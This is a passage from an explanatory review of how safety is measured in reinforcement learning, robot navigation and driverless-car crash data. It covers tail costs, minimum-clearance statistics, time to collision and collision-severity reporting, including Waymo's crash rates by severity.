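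However, eight of the nine also exceeded the mean budget, so an ordinary results table would have shown that something was wrong. Only CPO stayed within it, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. The worst tenth of its episodes produced about 73% of its total cost. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9, against more than 25 for the best methods, so it isn't an example of a capable policy that occasionally fails severely.

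Mean cost was also a poor guide to tail cost. FOCOPS on PointGoal1 and SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 had mean costs of 52 and 51 but tail costs of 134 and 455. The 455 figure comes from a single training run.

Two more results, from a second set of tests, also looked safe on average. On PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box to a goal, one method had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. Both methods had returns of about zero.

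Hou and colleagues trained 175 policies, using seven methods on five simulated tasks. For 18 of them, about 10%, the mean cost was within budget but the estimated tail cost exceeded it. The cost combined a small penalty for large actions with an occasional spike, which they designed as a stress test and not as a model of physical danger. Hidden tails were therefore not isolated cases in these simulations, but the 10% rate is weak evidence of how common they would be on real robots.

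### Can training bring the tail down?

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to reduce the tail on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 38 training runs of four stricter kinds:

- Thirteen runs trained a network to predict which situations lead to violations, and used its predictions to decide when safety should take priority over reward.
- Four runs showed the policy how much of its budget was left and replaced its reward with a penalty once it overspent. The idea comes from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Saute RL*, who aim to keep every episode within budget.
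- Twelve runs adjusted the weight on cost using the most recent training episodes, with a measure of the tail in place of the mean.
- Nine runs predicted a range of possible future costs for each action and penalised the upper end of that range.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

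A robot that achieves nothing may still run up such a cost by stopping inside a hazard, where it incurs more cost at every step. The highest-cost navigation episodes did accumulate cost over long stretches, which fits this explanation, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't isolate the cause. They also trained each configuration with only one seed.

Results were much better in locomotion, where a simulated body has to run without exceeding a speed limit and each time step over the limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming tested a method called OQ-SAC, which penalises the upper part of the predicted cost distribution and tries promising actions more boldly during training. It was tail-safe on every training seed for three of four bodies, with average tail costs of 0, 0.9 and 1.0. On the fourth, Walker2d, four of five seeds passed and the other narrowly failed, with a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian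 passed on two bodies, but its tail cost averaged 597 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

OQ-SAC's success doesn't seem to depend on its particular design. Versions without the tail penalty, or without the bolder exploration, were also tail-safe on the two bodies tested. Training with a lower mean budget also worked in some cases. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a training budget of 10 and on Hopper, a one-legged body, with a budget of 5. PPO-Lagrangian passed on Hopper but failed on HalfCheetah at every budget tried. These were single-seed tests, but a lower training budget is easy to try before adopting a more complicated method.

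Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the tail when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. In 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode stayed within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of test episodes were both safe and high-return. The explanation is plausible because a runner can slow down slightly and still earn most of its reward, while a robot whose route is full of hazards has no such easy compromise. But at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

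Varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1 gave inconclusive results. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 while its tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. But with two hazards, the return was below zero and the tail cost was 116. This experiment, too, used only one training seed.

The two-hazard policy shows why reporting only the share of episodes within budget isn't enough. It stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177, about seven times the budget.

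### What a summed cost leaves out

CVaR depends on how researchers define cost. With Safety Gym's default costs, a robot that drives slowly through a marked circle for 100 steps has an episodic cost of 100, while a robot that hits a pillar at full speed and bounces off after one step has a cost of 1. Because CVaR is calculated from these totals, it can be high because of many light violations or low despite a violent crash.

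Ray and colleagues defended adding up costs, arguing that equal sums typically mean equal safety risk. This is reasonable if every unsafe step is about equally bad, but not when a test mixes floor markings with solid obstacles. Their simulator returns a cost for each kind of hazard at every step, so authors could report pillar contacts separately from time spent in marked circles.

A sum also discards the order of events. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. Suppose two episodes each have eight unsafe steps, consecutive in one and isolated in the other. Their total costs are equal, but their longest runs are eight steps and one step, respectively. A shorter run isn't always safer, though, as with the collision guard that broke long pushes into several separate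 contacts.

Some failures don't enter the cost. In the locomotion tasks, only speeding counts, so a robot that falls over while below the speed limit adds no cost. A crash that ends the episode also stops cost from accumulating, so the worst episode may have one of the lowest totals. If only contact adds cost, a robot that misses someone by a centimetre has a cost of zero, so near misses have to be measured by distance.

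## How should minimum distances be measured and reported?

To detect near misses, researchers have to track the robot's distance from people and obstacles throughout every episode. This produces thousands of readings per test, and some common ways of reducing them to one number remove the dangerous moments.

### From one time step to one episode

The basic quantity is the *clearance*, the gap between the surface of the robot and the surface of a person or obstacle. If both are circles seen from above, the clearance to obstacle $i$ at time $t$ is

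$$d_i(t) = \lVert \mathbf{p}_i(t) - \mathbf{p}_{\text{robot}}(t) \rVert - r_i - r_{\text{robot}}$$

where each $\mathbf{p}$ is the position of a centre and each $r$ is a radius. Clearance is zero at contact and negative when two simulated bodies overlap.

Some papers instead report the distance between centres, which can make an encounter sound much safer. If the robot has a radius of 0.2 metres and the person a radius of 0.3 metres, a centre distance of 0.6 metres leaves a gap of 0.1 metres. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021), a test of a crowd planner on recorded pedestrian paths, counts a collision when the distance falls below 0.21 metres, so it presumably measures between centres. Readers can convert centre distances to gaps only if the paper states the radii or the distance at which contact occurs.

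With several obstacles, the number to keep at each step is the smallest clearance. The smallest of those over the whole episode is the episode's minimum clearance:

$$m = \min_t \, \min_i \, d_i(t)$$

Averaging the distances to all obstacles before taking the minimum would be a mistake, because 19 distant people would outweigh the one person the robot is about to hit. It also helps to report distances to people and walls separately, since a robot that stays close to the wall to leave room for people would otherwise seem to have constant near misses. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists distance to obstacles and distance to humans as separate measures.

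Averaging over time causes a similar problem. *Crowd against the machine* (2021), a simulated benchmark, averages the distance to the nearest person over the whole run. Suppose a robot spends 19 seconds three metres from the nearest person and one second at 0.1 metres. Its average distance is about 2.9 metres, and waiting in an empty corner could raise that average while leaving the minimum at 0.1 metres.

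The recorded minimum can also be too large because the closest moment can fall between readings. *Exploring Social Motion Latent Space and Human Awareness for Effective Robot Navigation* (2023) runs its simulation at four steps per second, with people moving at up to one metre per second. If a robot and a person approach each other at that top speed, they move half a metre relative to each other between readings. Suppose their centres pass within 0.45 metres, which is an overlap of 5 centimetres for the two circles above. If the closest moment falls midway between two readings, both readings put the centres $\sqrt{0.45^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.515$ metres apart, so the log shows a clearance of 1.5 centimetres and no collision. At 25 steps per second, the default in *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulator that replays recorded pedestrians, the log would show an overlap of at least 4.8 centimetres.

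Authors can fix this without running the simulation faster, by assuming that everyone moves in a straight line between readings. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the person's position relative to the robot at the first reading and $\mathbf{w}$ is their relative velocity, the closest moment comes after

$$t^{*} = -\frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2}$$

or at whichever reading is nearer if $t^{*}$ falls outside the interval. The clearance at that moment is $\lVert \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{w}\,t^{*} \rVert$ minus the two radii.

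Distance measurements in hardware trials can also have gaps. The outdoor robot that Yao and colleagues used finds people with a laser scanner that runs about six times a second, so a log of its own detections would have gaps between scans. The log would also leave out anyone the detector missed, which an independent measurement, for example from fixed cameras, avoids.

### From one episode to a thousand

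Papers often report the mean of the per-episode minimum distances. *CoCoNav* (2026) and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) both do this and call the result "minimum distance". If that value is 0.6 metres, the robot may have come closer than 0.6 metres in about half of the episodes, although the name suggests that it never did.

Suppose policy A has a minimum clearance of 0.50 metres in each of 1,000 test episodes. Policy B has a minimum clearance of 0.60 metres in 990 episodes and overlaps someone by 0.05 metres in the other 10.

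| Summary of the 1,000 minima | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 m | 0.5935 m |
| Median | 0.50 m | 0.60 m |
| 5th percentile | 0.50 m | 0.60 m |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.50 m | 0.535 m |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.50 m | 0.47 m |
| 1st percentile | 0.50 m | −0.05 m or 0.5935 m |
| 0.5th percentile | 0.50 m | −0.05 m |
| Smallest value | 0.50 m | −0.05 m |
| Share below zero | 0% | 1% |

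B looks better in the first four rows, even though it collides in 1% of episodes and A never does. Adding a standard deviation doesn't reveal this problem. B's result would appear as 0.59 ± 0.06 metres, which puts contact about nine standard deviations below the mean. A reader who assumed a normal distribution would conclude that B practically never collides.

The 1st percentile has two possible values because exactly 1% of B's episodes are bad, which puts it at the jump between the bad episodes and the rest. If the percentile is the smallest value with at least 1% of episodes at or below it, it is −0.05 metres. NumPy interpolates between neighbouring values by default and returns 0.5935 metres. A percentile can show collisions only if its level is no higher than the collision rate. If a policy collides once in 1,000 episodes, even the 0.5th percentile would not show the collisions. The smallest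 value and the share of episodes below zero don't have this limitation, so a results table should include both, alongside the 5th and 1st percentiles.

The most useful plot is a cumulative curve, with minimum clearance on the horizontal axis and the share of episodes at or below it on the vertical axis. A vertical line at zero marks contact, and a second line marks the near-miss threshold. The height of the curve at the contact line is the collision rate, and the rise between the two lines is the near-miss rate. B's curve steps up to 1% at −0.05 metres, stays flat, and jumps to 100% at 0.60 metres. On a plot 10 centimetres tall, the first step is one millimetre high, so the figure needs a second panel that enlarges the bottom of the curve, say from 0% to 5%.

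Francis and colleagues recommend histograms or other information about the distribution, especially for safety, because averages hide outliers. *SocNavBench* uses violin plots, which draw the distribution as a shape that is wider where values are more common. Its plots extend below zero for two methods that hit pedestrians, but they show the distance on every segment of the robot's path instead of one minimum per episode, so a brief collision is a tiny part of the shape. The benchmark also caps distances at 10 metres so that long stretches far from anyone don't inflate the average.

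The depth of an overlap is a poor measure of how hard the robot hit someone. If the simulator ends an episode at the first contact, the depth mostly reflects how far the two bodies moved during the last step. A lower sampling rate can produce a deeper overlap from the same collision.

### Where to draw the near-miss line

Thresholds for when a robot is too close to a person vary widely between papers. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* penalises the robot in training for coming within 0.2 metres of a person, but its discomfort measure uses 0.5 metres. *Exploring Social Motion Latent Space* uses 0.25 metres. Definitions of the same terms also differ. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) puts the edge of a person's "intimate" zone at 0.25 metres and of the "personal" zone at 0.45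 metres, while Francis and colleagues put them at 0.45 and 1.2 metres. Near-miss rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, whereas a cumulative curve of minimum distances lets readers apply their own threshold.

Human behaviour can help in choosing a near-miss threshold. *Move Beyond Trajectories* covers 181 runs along recorded pedestrian paths. The recorded people came within 0.3 metres of someone in 1.7% of runs and never within 0.21 metres, the paper's collision threshold. A real-time version of the planner came within 0.3 metres in 3.0% of runs and within 0.21 metres in 1.0%. The 3.0% includes the collisions, so the planner's near-miss rate is 2.0%. A threshold that ordinary pedestrians constantly cross would be a poor sign of danger, though how well near misses predict collisions is a separate question.

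### A positive average with a 30% collision rate

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, a simulated reaching study from November 2026, shows that a positive mean clearance can guarantee little. Its author, Ziyi Hao, trained a robot arm to reach past two upright pillars that the policy couldn't see. The pillars drifted by up to 15 millimetres around fixed positions, so the policy could learn roughly where they were, but it received no information about their thickness. Their radius was 30 millimetres in training and up to 55 millimetres in testing.

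Hao compared several rewards. One gives a penalty for each step inside a pillar and a small penalty for every step taken. Another adds a term that penalises the arm for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar's surface. For each reward, Hao trained 30 policies with different seeds and tested each on 50 goals, for a total of 1,500 episodes per pillar size.

| Pillar radius | Mean minimum clearance, no added term | Episodes with a collision | Mean minimum clearance, added term | Episodes with a collision |
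|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 9.6 mm | 6.5% | 47.9 mm | 0% |
| 35 mm | 4.6 mm | 30.1% | 42.9 mm | 0% |
| 40 mm | −0.4 mm | 66.7% | 37.9 mm | 0% |
| 55 mm | −15.4 mm | 90.4% | 22.9 mm | 5.3% |

Because the policy can't see the pillars, the arm moves the same way whatever their radius, so each extra millimetre of radius removes a millimetre of clearance. Without the added term, the arm passes 39.6 millimetres from the pillar's centre on average. At a radius of 35 millimetres, the mean minimum clearance is therefore still positive, at 4.6 millimetres, and only about 4 of the 30 policies have a negative mean, yet the arm hits a pillar in 30.1% of episodes. The problem is milder for policies trained with the added term, which have a mean clearance of 22.9 millimetres on the thickest pillars but still collide in 5.3% of episodes.

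Because the movements are fixed, the collision rates at different pillar sizes also give a cumulative distribution of minimum clearance. An episode collides with a 35-millimetre pillar if the arm came within 5 millimetres of a 30-millimetre one. So at the training size, policies without the added term collided in 6.5% of episodes, came within 5 millimetres or collided in 30.1%, and came within 10 millimetres or collided in 66.7%. Plotting minimum clearance at the training size would have predicted the collisions with thicker pillars before anyone tested them.

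A natural alternative to the added term is to make collisions more expensive. Hao retrained policies without the term, using 10 seeds for each of two larger collision penalties:

| Reward | Penalty per step inside a pillar | Mean minimum clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success rate, 55 mm pillars | Policies with at least 50% safe success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
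| No added term | 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| No added term | 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Added term | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

The largest penalty cut collisions at the training size from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only 3 of those 10 policies had a clearance above 20 millimetres, and most failed on thicker pillars. Hao's explanation is that the collision penalty is the same whether a policy passes one millimetre or fifty from the pillar, while the per-step penalty favours the shortest path. That fits the results, although an even larger collision penalty might work better. In a separate test with 20 seeds, policies that could see the pillars but lacked the added term still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training size.

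The extra margin made the path about 19% longer, and 5.7% of episodes at the training size ended without reaching the goal. The study covers only one simulated task with fixed pillar positions and measures clearance only from the tip of the arm, so the rest of the arm could pass through a pillar undetected. Collisions carried little penalty and involved no physical force. The study is good evidence about averages and margins, but not about injuries.

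### Leaving out the failures

Some papers calculate distances only over successful episodes. Soualhi and colleagues do this in a simulation study comparing rewards for robots in crowds. They argue that failed episodes are often short and end abruptly, which distorts measures such as minimum distance, and that the collision rate already covers the failures. The table gives their results for the navigation method AttnGraph in a corridor with 15 people, averaged over three training seeds. Time to collision is the number of seconds until contact if the robot and the people keep moving as they are.

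| Reward | Collision rate, all episodes | Minimum distance, successes only | Time to collision, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No term about people | 27% | 0.16 m | 0.79 s |
| Distance-based term | 31% | 0.34 m | 1.27 s |
| Relative-velocity term | 37% | 0.35 m | 1.30 s |
| Personal-space term | 23% | 0.67 m | 1.96 s |

The relative-velocity term more than doubled the minimum distance, but collisions rose from 27% to 37%. A reader who looked only at the distance column would think the robot had become safer. The personal-space term, which the paper proposes, improved all three measures.

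The argument about short episodes is reasonable for measures such as the share of time spent near people, since a collision after two seconds leaves little time to average over. It is much weaker for minimum clearance, because a collision sets the minimum at or below zero however long the episode lasted, and a safety measure should record that. Leaving out failed episodes removes the worst cases from the distribution. If policy B's 10 collisions ended their episodes, the average over its successful episodes would be 0.60 metres, as would every percentile, and B would beat A on every distance measure.

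As with navigation time, when failed episodes are excluded, a policy that fails in dense crowds tends to be measured on its easier episodes. Soualhi and colleagues noticed this when they restricted how far and how widely the robot could see. Some of the weaker configurations had lower success rates but larger minimum distances, and they attribute the larger distances to easier, less crowded encounters.

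*SocNavBench* makes episodes comparable in a better way, by comparing four methods on the 29 of 33 episodes that all four completed, so every method faced the same crowds. Episodes continue after a collision with a pedestrian, which kept those collisions in the data. The filter still removed episodes in which any method timed out or hit a wall or other fixed obstacle, so those failures need separate counts. To show how a robot behaves on successful trips, authors can plot a second curve for successes beside the curve for all episodes.

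Averaging only over dangerous moments can mislead in the same way. Yao and colleagues average distance over "danger steps", when the robot is in the path people are about to take. ORCA, an older planner that relies on everyone using the same avoidance rule, did best on this measure, averaging 0.50 metres compared with 0.44 metres for their own policy. ORCA also spent the least time in people's way, yet it collided in 27.52% of crossings, compared with 2.93% for their policy. An average over danger steps also doesn't show how often danger arises.

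### How precise is the curve?

A cumulative curve from 100 episodes is only an estimate. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, show how to put a confidence band around the whole curve of a policy's performance. For clearance, low values are the dangerous ones, so the main question is how far the true curve might lie above the measured one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a margin of

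$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ episodes at confidence $1-\alpha$. With that confidence, the true curve is nowhere more than $\varepsilon$ above the measured one. For 100 episodes and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.122, or about 12 percentage points. Vincent and colleagues recommend a slightly narrower exact version.

The band's guarantee applies at every distance at once, so readers can choose a near-miss threshold after seeing the data without weakening it. The band also requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. In simulated tests with robot arms, Vincent and colleagues built 100 bands for each of five tasks, using 40 episodes per band. The bands covered the reference curve from 1,000 episodes in 91% to 97% of cases. These tests measured reward, but the method works equally well for clearance.

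The band is too wide to be of much use for a 1% tail. If none of 100 episodes ends in a collision, the band still includes collision rates up to 12%. The margin shrinks to 3.9 percentage points at 1,000 episodes and to one point at about 15,000. In the example above, the band includes collision rates up to 3.9% for policy A and 4.9% for policy B, so it doesn't establish that A is safer. With fewer than about 600 episodes, it gives no lower limit on the 5th percentile of clearance.

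The band is so wide near 0% because its margin is the same along the whole curve, even though random error is much smaller there than near the middle, where it is largest and about half of the episodes fall on each side. A binomial bound on the collision count alone is tighter, at about 3% for no collisions in 100 episodes. It makes sense to use the band for the curve's overall shape and a separate bound for the collision rate.

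Both calculations assume that episodes are independent and drawn under the same conditions, and that the number of episodes was chosen in advance. Testing until the results look good violates the last assumption. The reaching study's 1,500 episodes are not independent, because they came from only 30 policies, all tested on the same 50 goals.

### When a larger distance isn't safer

A robot can stay close to people safely if it moves slowly or in the same direction as they do. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports an apparent example from simulated driving. A shield that replaces risky actions cut a learned policy's average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%, but the minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe road boundaries fell in 15 of 16 test settings. Tomashevskiy suggests that the shield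 intervenes only when driving close to others is unsafe, and therefore treats minimum distance as a secondary measure.

This is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The tables give the same standard deviations for collision rates as for distances in almost every setting, which is very unlikely to be correct. In one setting the minimum distance falls from 12.31 to 0.124, which may also be an error.

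Distance can also increase because a robot does less. When Hao doubled the weight on the added term, the mean clearance rose to 67.8 millimetres, but 3 of 10 policies almost never reached the goal. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) concludes that minimum distance is one of the aspects of movement that affect pedestrians' comfort, but not the dominant one.

Time to collision captures some of what distance misses, because it takes speed and direction into account. With $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ as before, it is the smallest $t \ge 0$ for which

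$$\lVert \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{w}\,t \rVert = r_{\text{person}} + r_{\text{robot}}$$

In a head-on approach, time to collision is the clearance divided by the closing speed. A robot 1.5 metres from someone, with the gap closing at two metres per second, has 0.75 seconds left. A robot following 0.3 metres behind someone and matching their speed is not closing the gap, so its time to collision is infinite. The first robot has to react immediately, although the second looks more dangerous by distance alone.

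Authors can summarise time to collision as they do clearance, by taking the smallest value over all people and time steps in each episode and plotting the distribution. Infinite values need a cap, or an average becomes meaningless, and *SocNavBench* sets it at 10 seconds. Restricting the calculation to successes causes the same problem as before. In the corridor test, the relative-velocity term raised time to collision from 0.79 to 1.30 seconds even as collisions became more common.

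Time to collision can also miss near misses, because it is calculated as if people keep walking in a straight line. A robot that passes two centimetres from someone on a parallel path is never on a collision course, so its time to collision stays infinite, even though the person would touch it by swaying slightly. Reporting both the minimum distance and the minimum time to collision for every episode captures this case as well as the fast head-on approach.

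## How should a report show how severe a collision was?

Minimum distance and time to collision describe the approach to a collision, but not the harm the collision does. A collision rate doesn't measure harm either, because it counts a brush against a chair and a blow to a person as one collision each, so a report needs separate measurements of severity. Researchers who study road crashes have the most experience measuring severity, and some of their methods also apply to robots.

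### What to record about a contact

| Quantity | In simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot hit | Exact, from object labels | Video or an observer |
| Impact speed | Exact | Motion tracking or the robot's logs |
| Change in velocity | Exact only if the simulator models masses and rebound | Accelerometers, or an estimate from speeds and masses |
| Contact force and pressure | Depends on the simulator's contact settings | Force sensors and pressure-sensitive film |
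| Damage | Only through stand-ins, such as how far an object moved | Inspection |
| Injury | Only through a model that converts impacts into risk | Accident records, since nobody can run this trial on people |

Besides what the robot hit, a report should also record who was moving and what happened after first contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), mentions a driverless Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and probably made the injuries worse. The speed at first impact would not account for that extra harm.

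Change in velocity, or *delta-v*, is one of the best predictors of injury when two vehicles collide. If two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ meet head-on at closing speed $v$ and don't bounce apart, then

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v, \qquad \Delta v_2 = \frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,v$$

When two bodies collide, the lighter one's velocity changes more. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 20 mph, the pedestrian's change in velocity (delta-v) is about 19 mph and the car's is less than 1 mph. A report that gave only the car's delta-v would make this collision look as minor as a parking scrape.

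Force also depends on how long the impact lasts. The average force on a body is its mass times its delta-v, divided by the duration of the contact. Suppose an 80-kilogram robot moving at one metre per second hits a person of the same mass, who ends up moving at half a metre per second. The average force is 200 newtons if padding spreads the impact over 0.2 seconds, but 2,000 newtons if a hard edge shortens it to 0.02 seconds. Simulators calculate contact forces from stiffness settings that developers often choose to keep the simulation stable, so a simulated force needs checking against a real robot.

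Workplace safety rules limit the force and pressure of contact between robots and people. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, to include the contact limits from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. The limits vary by body part and are stricter when the robot clamps someone than when it bumps them. For the chest, the 2016 specification allows 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for a brief impact, so the 200-newton limit in SafeVLA-Bench would be too high for clamping but acceptable for a brief impact. Pressure has separate limits because a corner hurts more than a flat surface at the same force. The limits are based on the onset of pain, so they can be used to judge whether contact was acceptable, but not to tell a bruise from a fracture.

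Researchers estimate injuries using injury risk curves, which give the probability of an injury at a given delta-v or impact speed. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, warn that these curves rest on assumptions about seating, seat belts and vehicle design, and that they tend to overestimate risk in light impacts. This overestimation is a serious problem for robots that touch things often. If a curve assigns a 0.1% injury risk to a harmless contact, 10,000 such contacts add ten injuries to the estimate.

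Whichever measure authors choose, they should count collisions *at or above* each level. As the robotaxi company Waymo explains for its own crash data, if a report counted serious injuries but not deaths, a system that killed people instead of injuring them would look safer.

### The one-millimetre rule

Benchmarks for robot arms often use object movement as a stand-in for collision. SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark, designates one object in each scene as a hazard to avoid. It flags a collision if the object's movements along the three axes add up to more than 1 millimetre at any time step, so a diagonal shift of about 0.6 millimetres is enough.

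*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used this rule to test a shield that corrects a pretrained policy's movements to keep the arm away from the hazard. The simulator also recorded whether the arm touched the hazard, so the same episodes give two collision rates. Both rates are averages over six kinds of hazard motion, with 624 episodes per kind.

| What counts as a collision | No shield | With shield | Reduction |
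|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard moves more than 1 mm | 65.62% | 27.27% | 58% |
| Hazard moves more than 1 mm and the arm touches it | 53.85% | 13.17% | 76% |

The shield looks considerably better under the stricter definition. With the shield on, about half of the episodes that the 1-millimetre rule flagged had no recorded contact between the arm and the hazard. Perhaps the arm pushed another object into the hazard. As with the contact detectors in VLN-SAFE, readers need to know the rule to interpret the rate.

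Agarwal also measured how far the hazard moved in scenes where it started out still. In collisions without a shield, the median displacement was 147.7 millimetres. With a shield guarding the gripper, wrist and forearm, it was 32.5 millimetres, so the remaining collisions were milder as well as fewer. Guarding the wrist and forearm in addition to the gripper cut the collision rate by 6.12 percentage points at the 1-millimetre threshold and 5.12 points at 10 millimetres. Most of that reduction was in disturbances of less than 50 millimetres, so the extra coverage probably does less to prevent the worst ones.

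How far an object moves is only a rough guide to how severe the collision was. The same push moves an empty cup much further than a full kettle, and a bolted fixture may not move at all when an arm slams into it.

In hardware trials, Agarwal counted contacts by observation. A small arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 7% to 43% and 44% to 86%, so the shield probably reduces contact on the real arm. The counts don't show how hard the contacts were.

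### The US crash-reporting order

Driverless cars have a much larger record of actual harm. In the United States, most of that record comes from crash reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency's Standing General Order requires a report when vehicle automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact.

NHTSA issued the current version, the third amendment, in April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. Earlier versions covered any physical contact with a driverless car. Teoh and colleagues explain that the current one sets property-damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new thresholds rather than better driving. Companies must still report any crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, so counts of those crashes are easier to compare over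 time.

The amendment also relaxed the rules for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays responsible. Companies no longer have to report a crash just because the car needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. The order may change again, since NHTSA asked for comments in 2026 on extending and modifying the data collection. Consumer Reports (2026) responded in May.

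### Waymo's crash rates by severity

The order requires crash reports but not mileage, so its data alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its September 2026 update covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June.

| Severity | Waymo, crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes |
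|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to those counts. There were only three serious crashes, but drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 58. Even at the top of the interval, the reduction is about 85% if the benchmark is right. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so one or two missing reports could noticeably change the serious-crash rate.

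Each level leaves out the many trivial crashes that would dominate a simple count. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mph. That figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a small change in the car's velocity would be a misleading measure of severity for them.

The measured severity of a collision also depends on whose damage the report includes. Of the Waymo crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, only about one in six involved an airbag deploying in the Waymo, so counting only deployments in Waymo's own cars would have missed most of these crashes.

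### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. The traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

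Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo raises the injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment at the other two levels, which if anything makes human drivers look better.

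Another possible error is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure, as Waymo does.

Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers several operators and crashes from 2021 to 2024, found an injury in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, 44% involved an injury, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty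 cars don't explain most of the reduction, but injury rates alone still make a fleet that often drives empty look safer than it is.

Towing is a poor measure of damage for a similar reason. Operators tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has only a broken sensor. In the full set of reports, which runs to August 2026, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. No reversing crashes qualified when the count included only tows of the other vehicle.

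### Can an operator mark its own work?

Waymo decides which results to put first. According to Waymo (2025), the company narrowed its site's focus to the most severe outcomes in June 2025. That choice is sensible for measuring harm, but a company could also make it because it liked the results. However, Waymo publishes its mileage, the identifier of each crash report and the rates for minor crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

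In a more independent check, Teoh and colleagues read the federal crash descriptions through 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met that standard. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The agreement with Waymo's own result makes it unlikely that the result depends on the company's choice of benchmark. But the mileage came from Waymo, and the judgements were subjective.

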